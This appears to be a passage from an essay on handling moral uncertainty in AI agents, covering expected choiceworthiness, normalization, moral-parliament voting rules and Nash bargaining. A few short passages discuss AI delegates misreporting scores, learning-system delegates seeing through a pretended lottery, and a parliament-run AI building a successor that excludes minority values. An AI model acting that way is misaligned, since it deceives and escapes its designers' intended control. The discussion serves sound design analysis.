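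However, even this comparison assumes that T2 values people as highly as T1 does. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Thomas, who used to think human welfare was ten times as valuable as animal welfare because humans are rational as well as sentient. He now thinks they are equally valuable. He may have decided that rationality adds nothing, which lowers the value of human welfare to that of animal welfare, but someone else could reach the same position by raising the value of animal welfare instead. Both people would rank every option identically, but the second would think ten times as much was at stake. If T2 lowers the value of human welfare in this way, to a tenth of its value under T1, k falls to (n − 1)/10. MEC then selects the farm-animal programme only if it does more than 20.5 times as much good as the clinics.

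Other pairs of theories are even harder to compare. A prioritarian might give more weight than a utilitarian to people who are badly off, or less weight to people who are well off, and there seems to be no principled way to tell which. Sometimes a natural comparison exists but gives a result that is hard to believe. Brian Hedden considers treating a unit of total wellbeing as equal to a unit of average wellbeing, and imagines a policy that raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. MEC would recommend the policy to anyone less than 99.9999999916 per cent sure that the average is what matters.

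### Giving every theory an equal say

A designer who cannot find the right exchange rate can try to calculate one from the scores themselves. Normalization rescales each theory so that some feature of its scores, such as the gap between best and worst, is the same for all of them. In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which gives the best available option the same score on every theory and does likewise for the worst. This is range normalization:

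t′(a) = (t(a) − min t) / (max t − min t)

Here min t and max t are theory t's lowest and highest scores among the available options. Variance normalization instead uses the standard deviation, a measure of how far all the scores lie from their average:

t′(a) = (t(a) − mean t) / σ(t), where σ(t) = √[Σ (t(a) − mean t)² / N] and N is the number of options.

Only the division affects MEC's choice, because subtracting the minimum or the mean changes every option's total by the same amount. In the charity example both ranges are 100, so range normalization sets k at 1. The standard deviations are about 41.4 for T1 and 40.8 for T2, so variance normalization sets k at about 1.015. MEC selects the clinics in both cases, though under variance normalization they beat the mixed programme by only 60 to 59.3.

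In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, Sepielli (2013) objects that Lockhart's principle is arbitrary because one could just as well equalize the gap between the best option and the average. Amartya Sen made a similar complaint in 1970 about comparing different people's welfare, and his alternative amounts to equalizing the gap between the average and the worst.

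Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose choosing by a principle of equal say, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. Methods based on the gaps that Sepielli and Sen mention fail this test. If one theory rates most options as similar and a few as dreadful, and another is its mirror image, with a few splendid options, the two should presumably have the same influence, but each of these methods favours one over the other.

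Range normalization treats the mirror images alike but fails in another case. Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a version of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 per cent credence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. Range normalization gives the worst option on each theory the same score, so telling a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie therefore may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, and this would hold even if her credence in the second theory were 0.000001 per cent. Variance normalization does better, because a theory that sorts all options into two widely separated groups has a large variance for its range, and dividing by that variance shrinks the gap between the groups.

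Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord then give two more formal arguments for variance. The first starts from the fact that a theory on which all options are equally good can never affect MEC's choice, so a theory's influence might depend on how far its scores are from being all equal. With two options, each theory is a point on a graph, with its two scores as coordinates. The indifferent theories form a diagonal line, and a point's distance from that line is proportional to the theory's standard deviation. The same is true with more options, so giving all theories the same distance means giving them the same variance. But this relies on measuring distance in a straight line. Counting only the largest gap along any axis leads to range normalization instead, and adding up the gaps along all the axes equalizes the average distance from the median option.

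Their second argument is based on voting power. Suppose the agent's credence in one theory rises very slightly, and how the rest is divided is unknown. If equal say means that this rise is equally likely to change the decision whichever theory receives it, the right method is to equalize the average difference in value between pairs of options. If equal say means that the rise produces the same expected gain by the receiving theory's own standards, the right method is to equalize the variance.

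Variance is the only method that both arguments support, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively conclude that it is the best of its kind. Each argument relies on a choice that they regard as the most natural, and they concede that "mathematical taste" might lead someone to another distance. But a view about animals is unlikely to be the reason a designer prefers straight-line distance.

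### Adding an option that neither theory would choose

Suppose someone proposes a fourth use for the charity budget. Option D would close hospitals and help animals just enough to score 0 on T2, the same as the clinics. It scores −200 on T1, so the clinics Pareto-dominate it and nobody would choose it. But adding D stretches T1's range from 100 points to 300 and leaves T2's at 100, so range normalization now sets k at 3. The totals become 60 for the clinics, 99 for the mixed programme and 120 for farm animals. Adding an option that T1 rates as terrible has therefore moved the whole budget away from people.

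The table shows what happens under each of the methods in this debate.

| Feature made equal | k with A, B, C | MEC's choice | k after adding D | MEC's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range (Lockhart) | 1 | A | 3 | C |
| Variance (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord) | 1.015 | A | 2.80 | C |
| Average distance from the median | 1 | A | 2.43 | C |
| Average gap between pairs | 1 | A | 2.76 | C |
| Best minus average (Sepielli's example) | 0.9 | A | 1.74 | B |
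| Average minus worst (Sen's example) | 1.1 | B | 5.1 | C |

All six methods change their choice when D is added, and a less extreme option can also change the result. Under range normalization, an option worth 0 on T2 moves the budget to the mixed programme once its T1 score falls below −5, and to farm animals once it falls below −95. Someone who wants the money to go to animals therefore has a reason to propose options that would be terrible for people, and an opponent can propose options that would be terrible for animals.

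*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives a similar example. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether only humans count morally or all sentient creatures do. He has four applications, which score as follows.

| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
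| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The migraine research is no better than the leaflets on either theory, so including it among the applications should not change the result. But if Abdullah divides his credence equally between the two theories, both range and variance normalization favour eradicating the disease when the migraine application is absent and cash transfers when it is present. Including an application that is awful for rats therefore changes the result to one that is better according to the theory on which rats don't count.

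Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a bargaining rule intended to do without a common scale, but they also suggest repairing MEC by measuring the spread only among options that are not Pareto-dominated. D then drops out of the calculation, and the clinics win again. The repair does not help if D is changed slightly. Suppose option E replaces D, with the same score of −200 on T1 but 101 on T2, one point more than the farm-animal programme. Nothing dominates E, so it stays in the calculation, and k is about 2.97 under range normalization. MEC again gives the money to farm animals, and E is still the worst option by expected choiceworthiness. The repair seems worth having, but it stops only the crudest way of manipulating the menu.

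Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to measure each theory's spread across every set of options the agent might face, weighted by how likely each set is, rather than normalizing separately in each decision. One extra proposal would then barely affect k. They call this a broad method and the usual kind a narrow one, and they show that narrow methods can lead to circular choices. When there are only two options, any narrow method gives each theory's preferred option the same high score and the other option the same low score, so the option favored by theories with more total credence wins. In their example, three theories with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 rank three options so that, in pairwise choices, the second beats the first, the third beats the second and the first beats the third.

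Broad methods are harder to use in an AI agent because someone has to specify how likely each set of options is. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would use the decision-maker's "fundamental prior", the probabilities it starts with before learning anything. They accept that this would be much harder to apply, but reply that they are describing which choice is correct, not giving a method for finding it. Someone programming an agent still needs that method. Suppose one designer considers mostly medical decisions, across which T1's scores are spread three times as widely as T2's. Then k is 3, and the charity budget goes to farm animals. Another designer who is thinking of farms might get a k below 1 and fund the clinics. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that even the list of all possible options might include dominated ones, which ideally should not affect the choice.

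Perhaps nothing removes this dependence entirely. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, reports that a normalization that never selects a dominated option and does not let one theory dictate cannot be independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying. Vulnerability to lying is a problem if the people who supply the scores care about the result. The post concedes that the search for a principled method failed in a certain sense.

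### Whether equal say is neutral

Giving every theory an equal say looks neutral because it ignores what the theories are about. Lockhart called his version "a principle of fair competition among moral theories" and compared it with counting every vote equally, however strongly the voters feel. But fairness matters because people can be treated unfairly, which is not true of theories. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objects that the principle treats theories equally even when more is at stake under one theory than under another.

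MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord develop this objection with an example close to the charity budget. It compares three outcomes, which contain no sentient creatures, 100 humans, and 100 humans with 800 animals. If animals count, each is half as valuable as a human. A theory that counts only humans scores the outcomes 0, 100 and 100, while a theory that also counts animals scores them 0, 100 and 500. Range normalization shrinks the second theory's scores to 0, 20 and 100. A person who comes to believe that animals matter must then also accept that humans matter only a fifth as much as before, which does not seem to follow. In another of their examples, Meursault gradually decides that art has no value, then that other people's welfare gives him no reason to act, and finally that his own happiness is worthless. It would be natural for him to think that less and less was at stake. But if every theory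 must have the same spread, whatever he still values becomes more important at each step, until he values nothing.

A believer in T2 therefore has a reason, based on T2 itself, to reject equal say. She thinks the world contains far more that matters than T1 implies, because there are billions of animals, and normalization removes that difference before the theories are compared. A believer in T1 has no matching complaint. This is relocation in the strict sense, because the dispute over animals has become a dispute over whether one theory may have higher stakes than another.

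The objection is strongest when equal say is supposed to show how theories really compare, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether it can. They also discuss using it more modestly, either as a deliberate correction to keep high-stakes theories from having too much influence or as a fallback for theories that have no true exchange rate. The fallback is easier to defend, because then T2 has no correct scale for normalization to distort. If the credences are shares of a population, equal say can also be justified by equality between people, as in range voting, where everyone scores the options on the same scale. That political principle has a good deal of support, but it is still a moral principle, and it doesn't explain why one agent should treat all its doubts as equally weighty.

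### Low credence and enormous stakes

The main practical reason to normalize is to prevent fanaticism, in which improbable theories with enormous stakes dominate MEC. Even if the agent's credence in T2 were only 0.01, MEC would give the whole budget to farm animals once k passed about 129. The obvious comparison between T1 and T2 could make k that large, since k would exceed 129 if the farm-animal programme did more than 130 times as much good as the clinics.

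Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, show the problem with a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms in a burning building. The right-hand room holds a collapsed person who will otherwise die. The left-hand room has a 50 per cent chance of still holding four residents. The robot has 0.99 credence in utilitarianism, which favours the left-hand room because the expected number of lives saved is 2 rather than 1. It scores the left-hand room −1 and the right-hand room −2. The robot has 0.01 credence in a duty-based theory, which requires it to save the person in immediate danger and scores the left-hand room −10,000 and the right-hand room −1,000. MEC gives the left-hand room −100.99 and the right-hand room −11.98, so the robot goes right, even though it is 99 per cent sure of the theory that favours going left.

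Range normalization reverses this result. Each theory now gives 1 to the room it prefers and 0 to the other, so the left-hand room wins by 0.99 to 0.01. Szabo and colleagues object that the gap between the scales cannot be "normalised away", because some obligations are meant to carry that much force. International law, for example, forbids torture whatever the consequences. They keep the scales and change the rule for combining them. One rule they propose is to choose the option with the highest credence-weighted median score, and they prove that this rule is not fanatical. With only two theories, though, the median is always the score given by the theory with more than half the credence, so in both the fire and the charity example the rule chooses the same option as My Favourite Theory.

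Normalizing within each decision has the same drawback whenever there are only two options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60 per cent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent that it is as bad as cannibalism, who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Avoiding meat seems sensible for this person. But if the only options are meat and vegetables, narrow normalization gives meat 0.6 and vegetables 0.4. MEC therefore favours meat and loses its intended advantage over My Favourite Theory, which was that it took account of the stakes.

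A broad method can keep some of that sensitivity. If most of the agent's decisions are unimportant according to a theory and a few are grave, the theory can have a large influence on the grave ones, while a theory on which everything is grave gets scaled down everywhere. A theory with a credence of 0.01 could still determine the choice between two options, but only if the gap between them were more than 99 times as large on its normalized scale as on its rival's. However, Gustafsson argues that variance normalization can recommend the same kind of self-defeating sequence of choices that led him to give up My Favourite Theory.

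How much fanaticism to prevent is disputed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. She learns that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving their suffering. Many people would think this a mistake, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not certain that it is, or that any reasonable rule could avoid such conclusions.

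## Voting rules for the delegates

A delegate can choose between clinics and farm animals without anyone deciding what a point on T1 is worth on T2, so voting seems to avoid the problem of comparing theories. But the designer has to choose a voting rule, and that choice can change the result even if no delegate's views change.

### Five ways to count the votes

In the charity example, a parliament of 100 has 60 delegates for T1 and 40 for T2. The table shows what happens if the delegates vote honestly and make no deals.

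| Rule | What each delegate does | How the rule picks a winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Votes for one option | Most votes | A, by 60 to 40 |
| Approval | Votes for every acceptable option | Most votes | A or B, depending on what counts as acceptable |
| Borda | Ranks the options | An option gains a point for each option below it in a ranking and loses one for each above it; highest total wins | A, with 40 points to 0 for B and −40 for C |
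| Range | Scores each option from 0 to 100 | Highest average score | A, by 60 to 59 |
| Proportional chances | Votes for one option | A lottery in which an option's chance equals its share of the votes | 60 per cent chance of A, 40 per cent chance of C |

Plurality voting always gives the same result as My Favourite Theory when there are two theories, but it may not when there are more. In an example from Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a hungry village could clear a forest for grazing, which would starve an endangered species of monkey. One view with a credence of 0.4 would save the forest, and two views with credences of 0.3 each would clear it. My Favourite Theory saves the forest, but plurality voting clears it by 60 to 40. The result could change again if the village could also clear just part of the forest, because the two views in favour of clearing might want different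 amounts cleared and split their votes. Delegates in Rethink Priorities' own tool choose among many ways of dividing a budget, so the organisation expects plurality voting to match My Favourite Theory most of the time.

Approval voting needs a standard of acceptability. By default, delegates in the tool approve any option that achieves at least 80 per cent of the best possible score on their theory. At that level, T1's delegates approve only the clinics and T2's only farm animals, so the clinics win. At 50 per cent, all 100 delegates approve the mixed programme and it wins. An option's percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 200 points to every score does not change how T1 or T2 ranks options or lotteries, but it would give the mixed programme 265 out of 300 on T1 and 250 out of 300 on T2, so every delegate would approve it at the 80 per cent level. Theories with a criterion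 of permissibility avoid this problem because their delegates can use that criterion as the standard.

Range voting gives the same result as MEC with range normalization if the delegates are honest. If T2's delegates exaggerated and gave the mixed programme 100, its average would rise to 79 and it would win. If T1's delegates responded by giving it 0, its average would fall to 40 and the clinics would win again. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord don't consider this a problem, because the uncertain person already knows how each theory ranks the options and so can't be misled by exaggerated scores. This holds for an AI agent that reads the scores from a table, but not for one in which separate AI systems play the delegates and report their own scores.

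People's moral views may give them reasons to prefer one voting rule to another. Approval voting suits a theory that divides acts into permissible and forbidden, while a utilitarian, who cares how much better one option is than another, has a reason to prefer range voting. A disagreement between them over the rule would be relocation in the strict sense. But believers in T1 and T2 both care about amounts, and nothing in their views about animals favours either rule. T2's supporters may dislike plurality voting because they are in the minority, and T1's supporters would dislike it for the same reason if the credences were reversed.

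### When theories only rank the options

Some ethical theories rank actions but don't score them. Kant held that murder is worse than lying and that lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it may make no sense to ask which gap is larger. William MacAskill argued in 2016 that an agent unsure between such theories should use the Borda rule, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord later developed the argument.

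They start with Julia, a judge who is very confident that the defendant, Smith, is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, he will go free later, with much less risk of a riot. She has three theories:

- Utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.35, ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal.
- Common-sense morality, with 0.34, ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction.
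- A duty-based theory, with 0.31, ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction.

Julia should convict under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing whichever option is most likely to be permissible. But she is certain that a retrial is at least second best, and that seems to matter more than a difference of one percentage point. In a parliament of 100 delegates, the retrial wins under the Borda rule, with 68 points to −8 for acquittal and −60 for conviction.

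Condorcet methods also choose the retrial. They compare the options in pairs and select any option that beats each of the others. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet began arguing over such rules in the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* finds good arguments on both sides. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer the Borda rule because of how it responds when credences change. In another of their examples, Jane, a military commander, must get aid through enemy territory. One Condorcet method selects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, which at first is arming her soldiers more heavily. New arguments then raise her credence in a strict view against killing from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now selects bombing an ammunition factory, which the strict view ranks below arming the soldiers. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every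 Condorcet method can go wrong in this way. The Borda rule cannot, and in Jane's case its selection changes from the strict view's last choice to its second choice.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord single out the Borda rule from similar rules by adding a condition called Cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if every pair is evenly matched. T1 and T2 rank the clinics, the mixed programme and farm animals in opposite orders, so with equal credence in each theory the three options would tie, however good the mixed programme was. This is an odd result for a procedure whose main appeal is compromise. They reply that preferring the middle option would be a kind of risk aversion, which they reject as the default when theories supply scores. The reply is reasonable if the rankings are all anyone knows. They prefer variance normalization when theories do supply scores, because they think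 the Borda rule throws that information away.

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda rule seems to turn rankings into scores after all, since each step down a ranking lowers an option's score by the same number of points. He also objects that the result depends on how one divides up the options. The charity budget shows that this can change the winner. If one copy of the mixed programme is added that is slightly worse on both theories, the original mixed programme wins by 100 points to 60 for the clinics. If two slightly worse copies of the farm-animal programme are added instead, farm animals win by 160 to 80. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the rule "highly and implausibly sensitive" to inferior options and near-copies.

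MacAskill proposes measuring options by something other than their number, so that splitting one into several would not increase its influence. Tarsney doubts that any natural measure ignores irrelevant details of the situation. He prefers a Condorcet method, the uncovered set, which rejects an option if another option beats both it and everything it beats. In the charity example, this leaves only the clinics, with or without the copies. But the method can leave several options, and an AI agent would then need another rule to choose between them.

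### Kira's dinner

My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie for Kira, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine with clams, but Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the lentil curry. Their description of the case implies the following rankings.

| Delegates | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for human welfare | Pie | Linguine | Curry |
| 30 for vertebrate welfare | Linguine | Curry | Pie |
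| 10 for all animals | Curry | Unclear | Unclear |
| 20 against pork | Linguine and curry, tied | – | Pie |

No ordinary way of counting these preferences selects the curry. The linguine beats it by 70 to 10 head to head, with 20 delegates indifferent. The linguine also wins easily under the Borda rule, with the curry last or joint last. If delegates approve whatever their theory permits, the linguine gets 50 votes, the pie 40 and the curry 30. The result under plurality voting depends on the 20 delegates who oppose pork. The linguine wins if they all vote for it. If they all vote for the curry, the pie wins with 40 votes to 30 for each of the others.

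The curry can therefore win only through negotiation. Newberry and Ord point out that three of the four groups strongly oppose the pie, and that the ten delegates for all animals have an incentive to talk the others out of the linguine. But this is a single dinner, so those ten delegates have no other votes to trade. An agreement on the linguine would also suit the other 90 delegates at least as well as one on the curry.

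The 40 human-welfare delegates might still give way because the difference between dishes is slight for them and grave for others. That is sensible, but it compares stakes across theories. Suppose each theory's best dish scores 100 and its worst scores 0. The middle dish is the linguine at 50 on the human-welfare theory, the curry at 95 on the vertebrate theory, and the linguine at 10 on the theory that counts all animals. Range voting then selects the linguine, with an average of 71 to 57.5 for the curry. If human-welfare points count for only a tenth as much, because little besides Kira's enjoyment is at stake, the linguine falls to 53 and the curry wins. So the verdict that seems to favour the parliament may come from the kind of exchange rate that voting was meant to avoid.

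### Bargaining as if a lottery will decide

The delegates falsely believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, so even a majority has a reason to bargain. The table shows why by listing each theory's expected score for the charity budget if the lottery were real.

| | T2's delegates vote for B | T2's delegates vote for C |
|---|---|---|
| T1's delegates vote for B | T1: 65, T2: 50 | T1: 39, T2: 70 |
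| T1's delegates vote for A | T1: 86, T2: 20 | T1: 60, T2: 40 |

If all delegates vote for their favourite, T1's expected score is 60 points and T2's is 40. Both scores are higher if the delegates agree to vote for the mixed programme. But each side does better by voting for its favourite, whatever the other side does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma and the delegates need a way to make promises binding. If they have one, all 100 delegates vote for the mixed programme. Without the lottery, T1's delegates know that their 60 votes will win, so they have no reason to bargain.

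Bostrom kept the lottery imaginary to avoid the harm of acting at random. *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization* shows how serious that harm could be in a parliament that picks one theory by lot and obeys it. Suppose one theory scores punching someone at 0.0002 and not punching them at 0.0001, while every other theory scores punching at 0 and not punching at 1,000. If the lottery picks the first theory, the agent punches them. Proportional chances voting is less crude because the delegates bargain first, and a real lottery adds no randomness if they all agree. But a single delegate in a parliament of 100 can refuse every deal and keep a 1 per cent chance of getting their way. An AI agent that made 10,000 such decisions would follow that delegate about 100 times.

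Newberry and Ord admit that delegates in a real parliament would eventually realise that votes are not really decided by a lottery weighted by vote share, but they say we can simply stipulate that imaginary delegates do not. This works for a person conducting a thought experiment, but it may not work for an AI agent whose delegates are learning systems. Suppose the delegates begin 99 per cent sure that a lottery decides, and the option with 60 per cent of the votes then wins ten times in a row. A real lottery would produce that result only 0.6 per cent of the time. If the only alternative is that the most votes always win, the delegates should now be about 63 per cent sure of it. They would learn nothing from unanimous votes, which have the same result under either rule, so the pretence would last longest in a parliament that always reached full agreement. Delegates built from language models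 might know about the pretence before any vote, because Bostrom described it on a public blog.

Once the delegates know, T1's majority can fund the clinics every time. The designer could erase the delegates' memories after each vote, although they might still need to remember binding agreements. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, one participant suggested replacing the delegates' intelligence with a fixed algorithm for deciding which deals to accept. That would preserve the false belief, but someone would have to define an acceptable deal. The same participant worried that intelligent delegates in a superintelligent AI would invent unexpected tactics, and doubted that these would bring the parliament closer to the right answer.

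Another participant reported a problem that two workshops had failed to solve. An AI run by a parliament might build a more powerful successor, and a majority could vote to leave the minority's values out of it. T1's 60 delegates could win that one vote and never have to bargain with T2 again. If the delegates believed in a lottery, they might agree to ban such proposals in advance, since any of them could be shut out. But a delegate who expected to gain little from future bargaining might prefer to try shutting the others out first.

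### Cycles and the size of a decision

Majority voting can lead to circular choices, just as narrow normalization can. Suppose three theories have equal credence. One ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and the last C above A above B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whatever the parliament chooses, a majority prefers another option, and Tarsney's uncovered set includes all three.

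Kenneth Arrow proved that this is one case of a general problem. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It always produces a consistent ranking, with no cycles.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the result.
- How the result ranks two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

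Majority voting on pairs does not guarantee a consistent ranking. The Borda rule lets other options affect how two options compare, which is why the copies changed its result. My Favourite Theory lets one theory decide every outcome. Arrow's theorem shows that a designer who relies on rankings has to accept one of these faults, but it does not show that a moral parliament is impossible. MEC avoids the problem by using scores, but it then needs a common scale. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, notes that Maskin considers Arrow's conditions too strict, especially the one about pairs.

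Choosing which fault to accept in a voting rule may not be a moral decision. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, lists moral uncertainty as a possible application of ordinal methods and treats a single decision-maker's choice of method as a question of rationality, not ethics. He adds that applying the same methods to a vote among people has substantive normative content. If he is right, ethical disagreement is less likely to return in the choice of voting rule when the parliament represents one agent's moral uncertainty than when it represents a population.

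A series of separate votes can also leave every theory worse off. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of delegates, who vote on three proposals one after another. Each proposal gives two of the theories a gain of 1 point, on their own scales, and the third a loss of 3 points, with a different theory losing each time. Each proposal passes by two-thirds to one-third. Every theory ends up with a net loss of 1 point, so rejecting all three proposals would have been better by every theory's standards. Gustafsson argues that My Favourite Option and the Borda rule can lead to self-defeating sequences too.

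If the delegates had voted on the three proposals together, they would have rejected them unanimously. Newberry and Ord accept that larger packages reduce the problem and that a single vote on everything would remove it. But a single vote would require an AI agent to consider every decision it might ever face before making the first. Newberry and Ord settle for convening the parliament when it seems intuitively appropriate, such as when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options are fairly well defined. A person can often recognise such occasions, but people who disagree about animals, as believers in T1 and T2 do, will also disagree about which stakes are trivial and therefore about when the parliament should meet. Someone who believes T2 would see a canteen's order for eggs from caged hens as a serious moral question, while someone who believes T1 may see only a question of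 price.

Newberry and Ord suspect that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting cycles. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that every approach to uncertainty is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent across choices. Removing the cycles may therefore allow a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes to determine the parliament's decisions again.

### Rival rules as parliaments with different procedures

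Newberry and Ord treat My Favourite Option, like My Favourite Theory and MEC, as a kind of parliament. Its delegates use approval voting, make no deals and cast no tactical votes. Ways of putting theories on a common scale become rules for how delegates fill in their ballots. Range normalization, for example, requires every delegate to give their worst option 0 and their best option the top score.

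Newberry and Ord concede that this could mean the parliament adds little of substance, since people who disagree about MEC and My Favourite Theory can continue the same argument over which voting rule to use. But they think that describing all the methods in the same terms makes them easier to compare and lets philosophers use results from political theory. Two examples give this some support. Moulin's theorem about elections gave MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord a reason to reject every Condorcet method at once, and voting theorists already knew that near-copies of an option cause problems for the Borda rule.

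The political language can also mislead, because outvoting a theory does it no injustice. Newberry and Ord describe My Favourite Theory as a tyranny of the plurality and remark that a dictatorship of this kind hardly seems desirable. The objection that the rule ignores the stakes does not depend on the comparison with a parliament.

At least one kind of parliament reaches a different result from older rules. With the charity budget, My Favourite Theory and MEC without rescaling both select the clinics, while a binding deal under the pretended lottery leads to the mixed programme. Newberry and Ord use a graph to argue that MEC tends to favour extremes. If T1's scores run along one axis and T2's along the other, MEC can never select an option that lies below the straight line between the clinics and farm animals. They suggest that some parliaments could. Their own preferred voting rule would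 not do so here if the two groups of delegates maximised their expected scores. If a mixed programme were worth 45 on each theory, the two groups would get 100 expected points between them by voting for their favourites. Any deal that gave votes to the mixed programme would lower that total, so at least one group would refuse. Approval voting could select the mixed programme if 45 points were enough for approval.

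Newberry and Ord compare specifying a moral parliament to finding the ideal form of government. Specifying a parliament should be easier in some respects, because the designer can stipulate that delegates are honest, keep their promises and believe in a lottery that does not exist. A constitution can't guarantee any of these things, and neither can a designer who uses learning systems as delegates.

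## Bargaining rules and the point of no agreement

If the majority always wins, T1's delegates have no reason to bargain, and the pretence of a lottery works only while the delegates believe it. Game theory instead offers a formula for calculating which bargain the delegates should reach. An AI agent could apply it without simulating any delegates. It would need the theories' scores, the credences and a disagreement point, which is the outcome assumed if the bargaining fails.

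### The Nash bargaining solution

The best-known formula comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. It selects the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt it to moral uncertainty by raising each theory's gain to the power of the credence in that theory:

N(a) = Π [t(a) − d(t)]^c(t), multiplied over all theories t.

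Here d(t) is theory t's score for the disagreement point. The formula excludes any option that some theory ranks below that point, and it counts lotteries as options.

Suppose that failing to agree in the charity example would leave each theory with its worst outcome, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). The mixed programme scores 65^0.6 × 50^0.4, or about 58.5. The clinics score 0 because T2 gains nothing from them, and farm animals score 0 because T1 gains nothing. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of clinics and a 40 per cent chance of farm animals scores about 51, and no other lottery beats the mixed programme. The rule therefore selects the mixed programme, whereas My Favourite Theory and MEC without rescaling selected the clinics.

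Nash's original formula has no exponents. He proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, consider plausible:

- Rescaling one party's scores does not change the result.
- No available alternative is better than the result for one party and at least as good for the others.
- If the parties have the same scores and the same disagreement score, they end up with the same score.
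- Removing an option that the rule would not have selected makes no difference.

The third condition treats the parties as equals, so we have to drop it if a theory with more credence should have more influence. The other three conditions do not show that the exponents should be credences, but the parliament suggests a reason to use them. If 60 delegates for T1 and 40 for T2 bargain as a hundred equal parties, Nash's original formula includes T1's gain as a factor 60 times and T2's gain 40 times. This ranks the options exactly as exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 do.

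The rule avoids two objections to its rivals. Splitting T1 into two versions with a credence of 0.3 each makes no difference, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6. Multiplying all of T2's scores by ten makes no difference either, because it multiplies every option's product by the same factor, about 2.5. The agent therefore does not seem to need k, the number of T1 points that one T2 point is worth.

### The exchange rate inside the formula

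However, the solution always implies a value for k. Maximising the product is the same as maximising its logarithm:

log N(a) = Σ c(t) × log[t(a) − d(t)]

Suppose the rule selects B, and the agent moves a small probability ε from B to some other option x. The logarithm changes by approximately

ε × Σ c(t) × [t(x) − t(B)] / [t(B) − d(t)].

This change cannot be positive, or the rule would not have selected B. So if the agent weights each theory's scores by w(t) = c(t) / [t(B) − d(t)] and adds them up, no option has a higher total than B. This is the same calculation as MEC, except that these weights replace the credences.

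In the charity example, the weights are 0.6/65 for T1 and 0.4/50 for T2. MEC uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4k, and the two pairs are in the same ratio when k = 65/50 = 1.3. With that exchange rate, the clinics score 60, the mixed programme 65 and farm animals 52. Bargaining therefore gives the same answer as MEC would if one T2 point were worth 1.3 T1 points. In general, k equals T1's gain divided by T2's gain, so the rule in effect counts the two theories' gains from the deal as equal.

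Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that two parties can bargain without first establishing an exchange rate between their scores. That is correct, since the bargain itself produces the rate. But range and variance normalization also calculate k from the scores, and they also treat the theories as equal in some respect. If there is a true exchange rate, all three methods ignore it. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd considers this objection to his own bargaining theory, whose result would not change if an agent moved its credence from a theory to a version with a hundred times as much at stake. He replies that there are no true exchange rates between theories. A believer in T2 who thinks the number of animals raises the stakes will not accept that, and she has the same complaint against the Nash rule as against giving every theory an equal say.

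The Nash rule still differs from MEC with a fixed exchange rate. If clinics and farm animals are the only options and the disagreement point is (0, 0), the Nash rule selects a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of clinics. The implied k is 60/40 = 1.5. With that k, MEC gives both options 60 points, so it ranks all lotteries between them equally. The Nash rule ranks its chosen lottery strictly above either option alone, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that no version of MEC does this.

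Treating all gains as equal also causes trouble when a theory assigns little or no difference in value to the options. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, notes that the rule gives almost no guidance if the agent has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. Such a theory never gains anything, so every product is zero. The designer could leave that theory out, but a theory on which the options differ by a millionth of a point would still get the full bargaining weight of its credence.

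### What happens if the delegates do not agree

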